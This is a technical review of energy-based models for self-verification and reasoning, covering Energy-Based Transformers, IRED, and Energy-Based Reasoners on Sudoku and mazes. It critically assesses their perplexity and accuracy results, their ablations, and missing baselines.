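Perplexity also gives the final answer little weight. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, one of which is the answer. If the model raises the probability of the correct answer token from 1% to 99% and changes nothing else, perplexity falls by only 4.5%. Raising the probability of every other token by about a twentieth of its value would lower perplexity by the same amount, even if the correct answer's probability stayed at 1%.

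These are the perplexities of the two models, where lower is better:

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BigBench Math QA | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BigBench Dyck Languages | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The EBT did better on three of the four test sets despite doing worse on the kind of text it was trained on. Gladstone and colleagues take this as a sign that EBTs generalise better, which is reasonable, though the evidence comes from only one pair of very small models.

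The Dyck perplexity matters most because the main selection results come from that test. The strings use four kinds of bracket, so a model that guessed evenly among the eight symbols would have a perplexity of 8. The EBT's perplexity of 125 suggests that it had barely learned to expect brackets, let alone to close them in order, even if the scored text included some English instructions. A short program can check whether a string's brackets close correctly, so the researchers could have measured accuracy exactly, but with models this weak it would probably have been close to zero.

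### More steps or more candidates

The researchers then measured how much extra computation improved perplexity on Dyck Languages, and how the result depended on the techniques for shaping the energy landscape. They trained one model with all the techniques and four others that each lacked one. The first two columns of figures are the paper's percentage improvements in perplexity, and the last is the difference between them:

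| Training set-up | More steps | More steps and selection | Added by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random step size | −1.47 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| No random number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 | 9.7 |
| No Langevin noise | 17.2 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 | 11.5 |

Langevin noise is the random noise added to each descent step. The last column is the most relevant to verification. A gain from more steps shows that the slope of the energy leads towards better predictions. Selection also compares the energies of finished candidates, so it tests whether the energy value is a useful score.

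With all the techniques, selection added 11.5 points. But the model trained without noise gained 17.2% from more steps alone, and selection then made it slightly worse. The best result with selection is only 1.5 points above the best result without it. All the runs used the same random seed and the table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether such a small difference would appear again in a second training run.

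Gladstone and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Training without noise explores less of the landscape, which helps a single descent but makes selection less useful. Selection may also make up for descents that stop short of the minimum. In that case, choosing among several would help if noisy training leaves each descent further from the minimum, but would add little if a single descent already gets close. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because it doesn't show whether the candidates were converging on the same prediction.

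The table gives percentage improvements but no starting perplexities. The paper defines improvement relative to the same model with the least computation it needs for a prediction, so a model that starts badly has more room to improve. The model with the largest gain may therefore not have had the lowest final perplexity. If the full model started at a perplexity of 125.3, an 18.7% improvement would lower it to about 102, and the geometric average probability of the correct next token would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%.

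Removing the random step size nearly eliminated the gains, and additional steps then made predictions slightly worse. Without a random number of steps, additional steps brought no improvement. Both results support Dai and Du's warning that a model trained on one fixed descent may not benefit from a longer one.

A useful comparison is missing. Given several candidates for the next token, a system could simply average their probabilities, which costs as many descents as selection but doesn't use the final energies. Suppose one candidate gives the correct token a probability of 20% and another gives it 5%:

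| Method | Perplexity on this token |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 10 on average |
| Average the two | 8 |
| Always pick the better one | 5 |

Averaging never does worse than picking at random does on average, because the logarithm penalises low probabilities so heavily. To show that the energy is useful for choosing between predictions, selection would have to beat the 8 from averaging in this example, not just the 10 from picking at random. Gladstone and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the EORM results similarly left out majority voting.

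With extra computation, EBTs improved by up to 29%, the paper's headline figure, while the ordinary transformer did not improve. A transformer's computation per token is fixed, so it could not have improved in this comparison. A fairer test would give the transformer the same total computation, for instance by making it larger. The 29% comes from a plot of how much worse the models do on unfamiliar text, averaged over the four test sets, so it isn't directly comparable with the 18.7% for Dyck Languages. The earlier abstract had "29% more than the Transformer++", while the conference version has EBTs improving performance at inference "by up to 29%".

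Gladstone and colleagues also report that extra computation helps more on less familiar text. They measure unfamiliarity as the perplexity on a test set divided by the perplexity on the training distribution. From the figures above, this ratio is about 1.3 for GSM8K and 3.7 for Dyck Languages. The relationship is roughly linear, but it is based on five datasets, and the largest gains come where the model predicts worst and has the most room to improve.

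### Five candidates, and ten against two

Another experiment measured how the benefit of selection changed during training. Keeping the best of five candidates improved perplexity by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later. (A third-party summary of the conference version gives the later range as 12% to 14%, with the same figures for the ablation.) In the main text, Gladstone and colleagues conclude that an EBT's ability to improve through verification grows with training.

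According to the appendix, this result came from Dyck Languages alone, and the researchers did not see the trend on the other benchmarks. They suggest that this may be because perplexity isn't a completely linear measure, so equal improvements in the model need not show up as equal percentages. If so, the rise on Dyck Languages could also come partly from the measure. A simpler possibility is that selection became more useful for brackets but not for ordinary language.

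Early in training, picking the lowest-energy prediction from ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than picking it from two. This finding is more revealing because it came from text of the kind the model was trained on. If lower energy always meant a better prediction, eight extra candidates could not make the selected prediction worse on average. The ranking was therefore sometimes wrong among the lowest-energy candidates, where selection depends on it.

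Gladstone and colleagues attribute the reversals to bad predictions with low energies but don't show an example. Every descent starts from random numbers, so some of the reversals could be chance variation between evaluations. Repeating each evaluation with new random starts and examining the tokens where ten candidates did worse would both help to identify the cause.

The advantage of ten candidates over two grew with training, which supports the researchers' view that the problem fades, at least for ten candidates and familiar text. But more training may only have made the false minima rare enough that ten random starts seldom find one, while a search with a thousand starts still would. In the Icelandic example, the almost entirely Chinese translation was the top choice only when the system had 1,024 candidates. The discussion section's conclusion that self-verification "scales reliably"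 goes further than a test with at most ten candidates can support.

Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it could fall even if selection made the prediction of one token in ten much worse, as long as the other nine improved enough. The predictions that got worse matter most to someone using the energy as a check.

### Projecting to 15 trillion tokens

The researchers extrapolated the five-candidate trend to 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text on which Meta trained Llama 3. They expect self-verification to provide a much larger benefit at that scale than any they measured.

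The researchers describe 15 trillion tokens as about 1,000 times their own data. With 33 billion tokens, the factor is closer to 460. This error is small on a logarithmic scale. The choice of trend is a bigger problem, because the curve comes from the only test set on which the benefit of selection grew. The researchers saw no such trend on the other three, so extending those results would give no reason to expect a large increase.

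Model size also changes between the two scales. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the EBT in these tests. A larger model's energy landscape might have fewer false minima, or it might have new ones that training descents never reach.

There is also reason to expect the benefit to shrink eventually. If training achieved its aim of a single energy minimum and every descent reached it, all five candidates would be the same distribution, and selecting one would change nothing. The gain can grow while training makes the ranking more accurate, but it has to fall if the candidates become more alike. Extending the early growth in a straight line would then greatly overestimate the later gain.

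So the projection is best read as a hypothesis. A first test that needs little compute would be to train the same small model several times longer and see whether the Dyck trend continues and whether it appears on GSM8K.

### Whether a high energy shows what the model doesn't know

Gladstone and colleagues also claim that the energy measures the model's uncertainty. In the few sentences they show, common tokens such as "the" and "but" quickly reach low energies, while "fox" and "problem" keep higher energies that don't settle as the descent continues. In a video clip, the energy falls when a blue garment comes into view and rises again when it leaves.

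The researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as a coin toss, and training on more text won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. To show that the energy captures epistemic uncertainty, they compare a passage that was probably in the training data with a random one from outside it. The energies are consistently lower for the familiar passage, and the researchers conclude that energy-based transformers learn to "know what they don't know".

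Two passages can't establish this, because the random one is both unfamiliar and, presumably, harder for anyone to predict, so its higher energies could reflect either kind of uncertainty. A better experiment would separate the two by using many passages that are unfamiliar but predictable, such as a new multiplication table, and many that are familiar but unpredictable, such as lists of lottery results. The two are easily confused. For example, the researchers treat "fox" as a token that is hard to predict, but most English readers could supply it after "the quick brown", so its high energy may reflect a very small model's failure to memorise the phrase.

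The free offset is another difficulty, because it can differ from one token to the next. These examples suggest that a consistent pattern might still emerge. The paper says that energies "correlate strongly" with difficulty, but it gives no correlation coefficient, error rate or threshold that separates known from unknown. It also doesn't compare the energies with the simplest alternative for text, the spread of the predicted probabilities, which an ordinary language model provides without extra computation. The paper acknowledges that language models can already express uncertainty in this way, and says the need is greater in video and other continuous data.

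Even a good measure of uncertainty would miss confident mistakes, such as a myth that most training documents repeat. To detect such errors by their energy, a model would need to assign them higher energy than it assigns to facts it has learned correctly, and none of the displayed examples tests this.

### Larger models and independent tests

In the paper's other well-known result, EBTs improved at up to a 35% higher rate than ordinary transformers as the researchers increased the training data and other resources. These tests included models with up to 800 million parameters, but they measured how well the models learned, not how well they selected among candidate answers, and many used the simpler training recipe. The advantage was slight when measured by computation instead of data, at about 9% according to the summary of the conference version.

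The image results don't test selection either. At the noise level used in training, the EBT's cleaned images were slightly closer to the originals than those of a diffusion transformer, a common type of image generator. At twice that level, the EBT's average squared error was 305, against 719 for the diffusion transformer, and it used 3 passes through the network instead of 300. This is good evidence that lowering the energy step by step is an efficient way to clean an image.

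*Energy-Based Transformers*, a blog article by Rudraraju (2026), reported in May that no independent laboratory had published a replication of the 35% result. None seems to have appeared in the rest of the year, for that result or for self-verification. Rudraraju also objects that the improvement from extra computation is in perplexity, not in scores on reasoning tests. The article counts GSM8K as a loss for the EBT, but the EBT had the lower perplexity there, which is the better result. The article's strongest sceptical argument is that an EBT is a transformer that refines its predictions in steps, and that calling its output an energy adds little. The gains from more steps are compatible with that view. Selection is harder to reconcile with it because selection uses the energy itself, so the missing comparison with averaging matters more.

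Later work has mostly built on the idea without testing it. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) adopts lowest-energy selection and treats the chosen candidate as the one with the highest estimated probability, but the EBT's training loss doesn't guarantee this. *NRGPT* (2025) presents a different energy-based language model and proves that, under certain conditions, its processing becomes gradient descent on an energy. Models that meet those conditions don't necessarily perform best.

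In *OpenEBFM*, the largest related experiment, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. The energy function scores a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network, instead of a proposed prediction. The model takes one descent step from a random state, and a separate output layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Because there is only one candidate, the system never uses the energy to choose between answers.

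Pu and colleagues measured accuracy on 19 tasks. With one of their three training collections, the largest energy-based model averaged 44.7%, compared with 39.8% for a GPT-style model trained on the same number of tokens, although the energy-based model needs more computation per token. On Dyck Languages, which tests whether a model can close brackets correctly, the energy-based model scored higher in eight of nine comparisons, but every model scored between 8% and 22%, and one of the smallest models scored highest. Even models more than a hundred times the size of Gladstone and colleagues' EBT usually failed this task.

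## Energy-based reasoners on Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles

Puzzles allow a stricter test of an energy than ordinary text does, because a program can check every answer exactly. The strongest published results for selecting the lowest-energy answer come from *Energy-Based Reasoners*, which William Chen, Alexi Gladstone and colleagues released in November 2026. Like two earlier systems, their energy-based reasoner (EBR) reasons by descending a learned energy.

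### IREM and IRED

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these reasoners, IREM. Its network takes a problem and a proposed answer, such as two matrices and their sum, and returns an energy. The system starts with random numbers as its answer and adjusts them to lower the energy until the energy stops changing.

The researchers liken learning the energy to learning a verifier, and they support this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. They define the energy as the number of broken conditions. This is quick to count, but finding values that break none probably takes exponentially long in the worst case. The researchers wrote that energy by hand, whereas IREM has to learn its energy from solved examples, using a loss on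 the end of the descent, as the energy-based transformer does. In plots for matrix problems, the learned energy still rose with the distance from the right answer. The researchers note that IREM has difficulty with discrete answers, such as the digits of a Sudoku.

The second system, IRED, trains the slopes directly. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, add random noise ε to a correct answer y and minimise, in its simplest form,

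$$\|\nabla_y E(x, y+\epsilon) - \epsilon\|^2.$$

If the correct answer is 1, adding noise of 0.5 gives a candidate of 1.5, where the energy's slope should be 0.5. Adding noise of −0.2 gives 0.8, where the slope should be −0.2. The slope always points away from 1, so a step against it moves the candidate back toward 1. IRED learns ten such energy landscapes, from smooth ones with a lot of noise to sharp ones with little, and descends through them in that order.

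Du and colleagues point out that correct slopes near the right answer don't guarantee that the lowest point of the whole landscape is there. The energy-based transformer has the same gap. IRED addresses it with a second loss, the pairwise one that Jiang and colleagues later used for EORM, which compares the energies of the correct answer and a corrupted copy. IRED therefore supervises the energies as well as the slopes. The researchers trained it on Sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits and also tested it on harder ones with 17 to 34:

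| System | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network without an energy | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED without the comparison of energies | 99.3% | 59.7% |
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |

Most of the improvement on harder puzzles came from the energy gradients and from taking several steps in each energy landscape. Comparing energies added 2.4 points on those puzzles and 4 points on a shortest-path task.

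Some of the failures were false minima. Du and colleagues found that IRED sometimes gave an invalid board a lower energy than the true solution. This is likely because its negative examples were corrupted copies of correct boards. A search for low energy can find boards with subtler faults, which the network never learned to rank.

### Descent on a hidden state

The EBR belongs to a family of small "looped" networks, which apply the same layers to a hidden state again and again. The state is a list of numbers that holds the network's current guess. For Sudoku, the EBR uses 256 numbers per cell. In an ordinary looped network, the output of each pass becomes the next state. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, the output is an energy, which scores the state, guides its refinement, signals when to stop and selects among finished runs:

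1. Fill the hidden state with random numbers.
2. Add a little noise, feed the state and the puzzle into the network, and compute the energy and its slope.
3. Take a step downhill, and rescale each cell's numbers to a fixed overall size.
4. Repeat until the slope is nearly flat or the allowance of steps runs out. For Sudoku, the limit is 64 rounds of 21 steps.
5. Convert the final state into digits with a simple output layer, the decoder.
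6. If there are several runs, keep the answer whose final state has the lowest energy.

The EBR assigns an energy to the hidden state, not to the grid. Many hidden states can decode to the same grid, and they need not have equal energies. A verifier is usually understood as a function that can judge an answer from any source. The EBR can't directly judge a grid from a newspaper or another solver, because someone would first have to choose a hidden state to represent it.

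Training compares the decoded answers from the last seven steps of each round with the known solution. It also varies the number of steps and the step size, as in the energy-based transformer's training. For Sudoku, the final version runs two descents per puzzle and trains on whichever comes closer to the solution.

### The convergence loss

Earlier researchers observed that a looped network called HRM sometimes stopped changing while its grid was still wrong. A system that treats a settled state as a finished answer would accept the mistake.

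The EBR's convergence loss trains the model to settle only when it is right. It first computes r, the average relative change in the hidden state over the last steps of a round, and converts it into a settling score

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(\delta - r)/\kappa\bigr)}.$$

The loss is −log p if the whole answer is correct and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05, which gives these values:

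| Change per step | Settling score | Loss if the grid is right | Loss if the grid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 |

The loss is large if the model has settled when its grid is wrong, or has not settled when its grid is correct. A grid counts as correct only if it is fully correct, so this part of the training uses a true correctness label.

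However, the label affects how much the state moves, not how low its energy is. Unlike IRED's loss, the EBR's loss does not compare the energy of a right answer with that of a wrong one. It also leaves the free offset undetermined.

There is still a reason, not given in the paper, to expect correct states to have the lowest energies. Step 3 fixes the size of each cell's numbers, so the possible states form a closed, bounded surface. A continuous energy on such a surface must have a lowest point, where the slope along the surface is zero. If training left no point with zero slope that decodes to a wrong answer, the lowest point would have to decode to the right one.

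This argument holds only if training succeeds completely, and training can correct only the states that its descents visit. The researchers acknowledge that runs can still settle at false minima. The loss also measures movement rather than slope, so a state that jumps back and forth across a narrow dip in long steps would count as unsettled even if the dip contains a wrong minimum.

### One run, and the best of several

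The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme has 422,786 difficult test grids. In Maze-Hard, the solver must find a shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. In N-Queens, a few queens are already on a chessboard, and the solver must place the rest so that no queen attacks another. In Graph Coloring, the solver must colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour.

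| Puzzle | One run | Lowest energy of several runs | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 99.4% | 99.9% | 5 |
| Maze-Hard | 87.4% | 88.3% | 5 |
| N-Queens, 8 × 8 | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| N-Queens, 10 × 10 | 99.51% | 99.99% | 20 |
| Graph Coloring, 8 and 10 points | no errors | no errors | 20 |

Nearly all of the accuracy in these results comes from single runs, which involve no selection among answers. On Sudoku-Extreme, the best single-run score from a competing model was 97.9%, and that model has 5 to 7 million parameters, compared with the EBR's 1.8 million. These results are therefore mostly evidence that following the slope of the energy finds right answers.

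Selection fixes many of the few remaining errors. On Sudoku-Extreme, it reduces the number of unsolved puzzles from about 2,500 to about 420. Its effect is easier to see when the researchers allow less descent and single runs fail more often:

| Rounds of descent | One run | Lowest of 3 | Lowest of 5 | Lowest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.04% | 98.21% | 99.15% | 99.57% |
| 16 | 96.83% | 99.37% | 99.69% | 99.81% |
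| 64 | 99.41% | 99.85% | 99.90% | 99.92% |

The paper doesn't test random choice separately, but the runs are independent, so picking one at random would on average score the same as a single run. With eight rounds, choosing by energy therefore beats random choice by 7.5 points. This is much more direct evidence than the perplexity gains of the energy-based transformer, because the score measures whether the whole grid is right. Accuracy also never fell as the number of runs grew, though the researchers tried no more than eight for Sudoku.

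They didn't test majority voting on the same runs. Suppose each run solves a puzzle 40% of the time and no two wrong grids match. With five runs, a score that always picks a correct grid when there is one would succeed 92% of the time. A vote would succeed only about 71% of the time, because it needs two matching grids or a lucky tie-break. Choosing by energy could therefore do much better than voting on hard Sudokus, but showing that it does would require comparing the two methods on the same candidates.

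GRAM, a looped model without an energy, was tested with voting, so it allows a rough comparison. Five votes raised its Sudoku accuracy from 90.7% to 95.3%, removing about half of its errors. With eight rounds of descent, selecting among five EBR runs removes almost nine-tenths of EBR's errors. But GRAM's runs may tend to fail on the same puzzles, which would make its errors harder to fix. Voting can also work very well. On 10 × 10 N-Queens, 20 votes raised GRAM's accuracy from 89.7% to 100.0%.

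### The energies of right and wrong answers

The paper plots the average energy during descent separately for Sudoku runs that ended right and wrong. The successful runs reach lower energies and have flatter slopes. However, the paper doesn't report how much the two groups overlap, or give a likelihood ratio or error rate for any energy threshold. The plot also combines different puzzles. Wrong runs presumably come mostly from hard puzzles, and the free offset may be higher for those puzzles whether or not the answer is right. The curves could therefore differ even if the energy couldn't separate right from wrong answers to the same puzzle.

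The selection results avoid this problem because they compare runs on a single puzzle. The researchers also tried keeping the run with the flattest slope, or the one whose state had changed least. Keeping the run with the lowest energy gave the right answer more often than either method, and nearly as often as an oracle that knows the solution. This suggests that energy indicates more than which run has descended furthest. The paper doesn't report a stricter test that includes only runs that had fully settled, some of them on wrong grids.

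That oracle isn't necessary for a Sudoku with a unique solution, because an exact checker would select answers at least as well as the energy does and would take very little compute.

The ablations used one random seed and trained on a single descent per puzzle. With the convergence loss, one run scored 98.96% and the best of five scored 99.79%, so selection removed 80% of the errors. Without it, the scores were 45.32% and 63.12%, so selection removed only a third of the errors. The correctness label may therefore make the energies easier to rank. But on many puzzles, the weaker model may also have had no right answer among its five runs for selection to find. The researchers credit the convergence loss with preventing overfitting when nothing else controls when training stops on a puzzle.

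Another ablation replaced the energy with an ordinary learned update, and single-run accuracy dropped to 60.05%. The drop probably overstates the advantage of using an energy, because the researchers kept the rest of the EBR's training unchanged. TRM, a larger looped model with no energy and its own training setup, scores 87.4%.

### Stopping on a flat slope

Stopping a run once its slope falls below 0.2 reduced the average number of rounds on Sudoku-Extreme from 64 to 5.6. Accuracy stayed at 99.41% for one run and 99.92% for the best of eight. With a looser threshold of 5, single-run accuracy fell to 74.2%, but selecting among eight runs raised accuracy to 95.7%.

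Early stopping contributes to the paper's main efficiency claim, that the EBR needs 345 times less inference compute than EqR, the next-best model. EqR scored 99.8% with 128 runs of 64 rounds each, which took about 210 trillion arithmetic operations per puzzle. Eight EBR runs with early stopping took 0.61 trillion. The EBR used a sixteenth as many runs, about an eleventh as many rounds per run and about half as much computation per round. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much compute EqR was given, and it does not measure how reliably a low energy indicates a correct answer.

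A flat slope shows that a run has settled, and the convergence loss is meant to make settling a sign of correctness too. Testing how reliable that sign is would require counting the wrong runs that also stopped early. The paper plots larger average slopes for wrong runs, but it doesn't report how many of them stopped early.

### When a longer path had a lower energy

On mazes, the first version of the EBR's energy favoured wrong answers. The energy is the sum of one contribution per cell, and the network learned negative contributions for cells on the path, so a detour could get a lower energy than a shorter path. For example, if each path cell contributed −0.1, a path of 111 cells would total −11.1 and a detour of 121 cells would total −12.1. The researchers fixed this by forcing every contribution to be non-negative, after which path cells added to the total. They could find and fix the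 problem because they knew what a good path looks like.

The benchmark's labels are also unreliable for mazes, because a maze can have several equally short paths but Maze-Hard accepts only the one in its answer key. Accepting any shortest path raised accuracy from 87.4% to 94.1% for a single run, and from 88.3% to 94.8% for the lowest-energy answer of five. About 7% of the single-run answers were right but marked wrong. The convergence loss uses the same kind of key in training, so it would discourage the model from settling on a valid path that isn't in the key.

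Selection added less than a point by either measure, which is no more than the variation between training runs. The researchers don't report how often at least one of the five paths was right, so it isn't clear whether the energy was a poor guide to the best path or there was no better path to select.

### What the training needed

The EBR learned from puzzles with known solutions, and some puzzles required several solutions each. On 8 × 8 N-Queens, where a board can have many valid completions, training with one solution per board gave 72.2% accuracy, training with up to two gave 90.7%, and training with all of them gave 100%. Training with all the solutions also made the model's answers more varied. In 20 runs on each 10 × 10 board, it found 92.0% of the distinct solutions that 20 runs could find, compared with 57.5% for GRAM. When a puzzle has several valid answers, one may have a lower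 energy than another even though both are correct.

Most questions people ask a language model have no complete list of right answers, and often no agreed test of correctness. Without such a test, the convergence loss has no label to use. Where an exact checker exists, a user can check candidates directly, although the energy may still help to find them. The most promising cases are those where answers are known for the training problems but not for new ones, as with mathematics exercises. EORM shows that correctness labels can train a useful ranking on such exercises, but nobody has yet trained an EBR on them. The researchers list language modelling and planning as open questions, and energies have given conflicting results on other small reasoning models.

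Sudoku may also be too easy to show much about reasoning in general. Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a version of Hopfield and Tank's 1980s energy. It solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme after 42 milliseconds of training on one GPU, and the puzzle's constraints can be seen in its weights. Whittington calls energies an extremely promising way to learn reasoning, but warns against using such "trivially solvable" puzzles to test whether looped methods scale. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) also relies on the structure of puzzles. It selects answers using energies built from stored memories and, for some tasks, a puzzle's global rules.

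### Logical Intelligence's claims for Kona

Logical Intelligence markets Kona as the first commercial energy-based reasoning model. According to the company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), a lower energy means a candidate is more consistent with the constraints, and the energy of an unfinished solution can show which part is broken.

Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that, in a public demonstration, Kona solved 96.2% of hard Sudoku puzzles in an average of 313 milliseconds, while a group of leading language models together solved 2%. The company had turned off code execution for the language models so that they couldn't solve the puzzles with a program. It doesn't report the energies of Kona's right and wrong grids, so the figures don't show whether energy scores could have identified the 3.8%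 of puzzles that Kona failed to solve.

Logical Intelligence's mathematics scores come from a different system, Aleph, which it describes as a tool built on top of a language model. Logical Intelligence (2026) reported in May that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems in formal mathematics. An exact checker decides whether each proof is valid.

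## Two experiments in which energy fell and accuracy did not rise

During training, the energy-based reasoner decodes the states that its descent reaches and compares them with known solutions. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a similar system that omits this step by default. On small logic problems, the system scored about 95% when it answered directly and about 56% when it first searched for a low energy. In a second experiment on finding shortest paths through networks, the energy fell just as steadily, but the score stayed between 0 and 3%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its models are very small.

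### A chain of eight hidden states

Johansson's system answers a problem in four stages:

1. An encoder turns the problem into a list of 64 numbers, h.
2. A planner sets up a trajectory of eight hidden states, z₁ to z₈, each also 64 numbers long. The first state starts as a copy of h, and the other seven start as random numbers close to zero.
3. The planner changes the states by 50 steps of energy descent.
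4. A decoder turns the last state, z₈, into an answer.

The idea is that the eight states will act like steps of reasoning, with the falling energy as a measure of progress. The energy combines three numbers:

$$E(h, z) = f(\text{step score},\ \text{transition score},\ \text{smoothness}).$$

A small network f turns three numbers into one energy. The step score is the average of a network's ratings of how well each state fits the problem. The transition score is the same kind of average for pairs of neighbouring states. Smoothness is the average squared distance between neighbouring states.

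Training uses a margin loss, like the one Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for translations:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; E(h, z^+) - E(h, z^-) + m\bigr).$$

Here z⁺ is a "teacher" trajectory, z⁻ is either a noisy copy of it or the planner's own output, and m is the margin. The paper doesn't explain how the teacher trajectories are made. Only this loss trains the energy, while a separate loss trains the encoder and decoder to give correct answers. In the default set-up, the decoder is trained directly on h, the encoder's output, but receives z₈ at test time.

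Johansson tested the system on three kinds of generated problem. In the logic task, the system must set five variables to true or false so that every clause in a list of three to ten clauses holds. An example of a clause is "A is true, or C is false, or D is true". The other two tasks are finding the points on a shortest path through a network and evaluating expressions such as (3 + 7) × 2.

| Task | Energy during descent | Score when decoding h | Score when decoding z₈ |
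|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Falls steadily | About 95% | About 56% |
| Shortest path | Falls steadily | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Arithmetic | Flat | Near zero | Near zero |

A baseline with no energy model scored about the same as direct decoding on logic. In the shortest-path experiment, the energy fell smoothly on all five graphs that Johansson plotted, but almost none of the system's answers on the task were right.

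### What the 56% measures

Johansson defines the logic score as the share of clauses satisfied, but a score of 56% is hard to reconcile with that definition because it would be much worse than guessing. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways of setting them, so setting each variable at random satisfies 87.5% of clauses on average.

The 56% figure makes more sense as the share of formulas in which every clause holds. Setting the variables by coin toss would satisfy about 45% of formulas of the kind described, so 56% would be slightly better than chance. The paper calls the shortest-path score accuracy per point, but a system that marked every point as off the path would normally get well over 3% of the points right. Counting only completely correct answers would explain both scores. The planner does far worse than direct decoding under either definition,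 but the stated one would mean that it systematically selects bad answers, while the other would mean that it has lost most of its information about the problem and is close to guessing.

Five variables have only 32 possible settings, so a short program could solve the task without a neural network by trying them all. The task is a useful test of the energy because every answer can be checked.

### Did the descent cause the drop?

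Johansson says the primary cause is the mismatch between the encoder and the planner. According to the paper, the distance between z₈ and h grows throughout the descent while the score falls, as the planner pushes the last state into regions the decoder's training never covered. A plot of decoded scores supports this by showing the encoder's outputs in a high-scoring region and the planner's final states in a low-scoring one.

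The mismatch is real, but the descent may not have created it. The decoder reads z₈, which starts as near-zero noise. It is therefore already far from a typical encoder output before the first step, unless those outputs are also close to zero. The default settings don't let it move far either. The step size is 0.01 and the planner limits the length of the gradient to 1, so 50 steps can move the state by at most

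$$50 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.5,$$

apart from a little added noise. If the 64 numbers in h were typically about 1 in size, h would be about 8 units from zero. The paper doesn't report their actual size.

Two of the paper's plots seem inconsistent, but they are consistent if the columns of the first are the eight states rather than the steps of the descent. Johansson describes the first plot as showing that the score is highest at the first step and then falls, while the second shows the score staying flat over 200 steps as the energy drops. In the text about the first plot, however, the score is highest "at t=1 (where z₁ = h)", and t elsewhere numbers the states, not the steps. On that reading, the first state decodes well because it starts as the encoder's output, the last state decodes badly, and 200 steps of descent do not improve it.

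On this interpretation, the fall from 95% to 56% comes from decoding an almost blank state instead of an informative one. The descent failed to repair the blank state, which is a less dramatic result than ruining a good answer. This might also explain what Johansson calls a spurious attractor, a cluster near zero where the trajectories for different formulas all end. Seven of the eight states start near zero, so the cluster may only reflect where the planner placed them.

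Decoding z₈ before the first step would settle the question. If the score is already about 56%, the descent isn't the cause. Johansson planned two experiments that would also help, one that starts all eight states near h and one that varies the number of steps from 5 to 200. They are among six ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time. The paper links to code to run them but defers the full numerical results to an extended version, so its explanations of the failure are still mostly hypotheses.

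### An energy with no information about answers

The other main diagnosis is better supported. The energy's training does not depend on whether an answer is right. The loss compares teacher trajectories with worse ones, so the energy can only learn what distinguishes the two. Johansson found that the energy correlated weakly with the logic score at every stage of planning, and concluded that it had learned the structure of trajectories rather than the correctness of answers.

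The design makes this worse in two ways. First, the energy averages over all eight states, but the decoder reads only the last, so descent can lower the energy by improving the other seven, which have no effect on the answer. Second, the noisy trajectories are very different from anything the planner produces. The noise typically moves each 64-number state by about 4 units, eight times the distance the default descent can cover. An energy that separates trajectories this far apart may be useless for comparing the ones the planner passes through. Johansson also suspects that the noise is too coarse, and proposes adding just enough to change the decoded answer, which would give the energy some information about the boundaries between answers.

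On arithmetic, the final energy and the size of the error had a correlation of r = 0.073, so a straight-line fit to the energy would account for only about half a percent of the variation in the errors. I would put less weight on this number than on the logic result. The score is 100 minus the average error, and it was near zero, so the answers were typically wrong by about 100 and there were few good answers that a low energy could have identified. The energy also varied by only about 0.004 across the region plotted. But some answers must have been much further off than others, and the energy didn't track those differences either.

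### Two fixes that address the decoder

Johansson proposes training the decoder on both kinds of input, with half the loss from decoding h and half from decoding the planner's z₈. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) supports this approach in image generation, where a decoder trained on encoded photographs turns a generator's hidden states into pictures. In the paper's simplified mathematical analysis, aligning the decoder on encoder outputs gains nothing if the decoder must also keep its original behaviour on them. Aligning it on generated states changes it most where the generator produces states that the encoder rarely does. In Johansson's system, most of the benefit would therefore come from the half of the loss that decodes z₈.

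The other proposal is an anchor, a penalty λ‖z − h‖² that pulls the states back towards the encoder's output, h. This could raise the score without any help from the energy. With λ = 1, the largest value in the planned tests, and a step size of 0.01, each step closes 2% of the remaining distance to h. Without the limit on gradient length, the last state would cover 64% of the original distance in 50 steps even if the energy were flat. A strong enough anchor would return h itself, which already scores 95% without planning.

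Neither change would in itself make the energy lower for right answers. If the decoder learned to read z₈ perfectly, the system might answer well, but answers with lower energy might still be no more likely to be correct. A repaired system would have to beat direct decoding to show that planning helps. It would also have to give right answers lower energies than wrong ones for the same formula before the energy could count as evidence of correctness.

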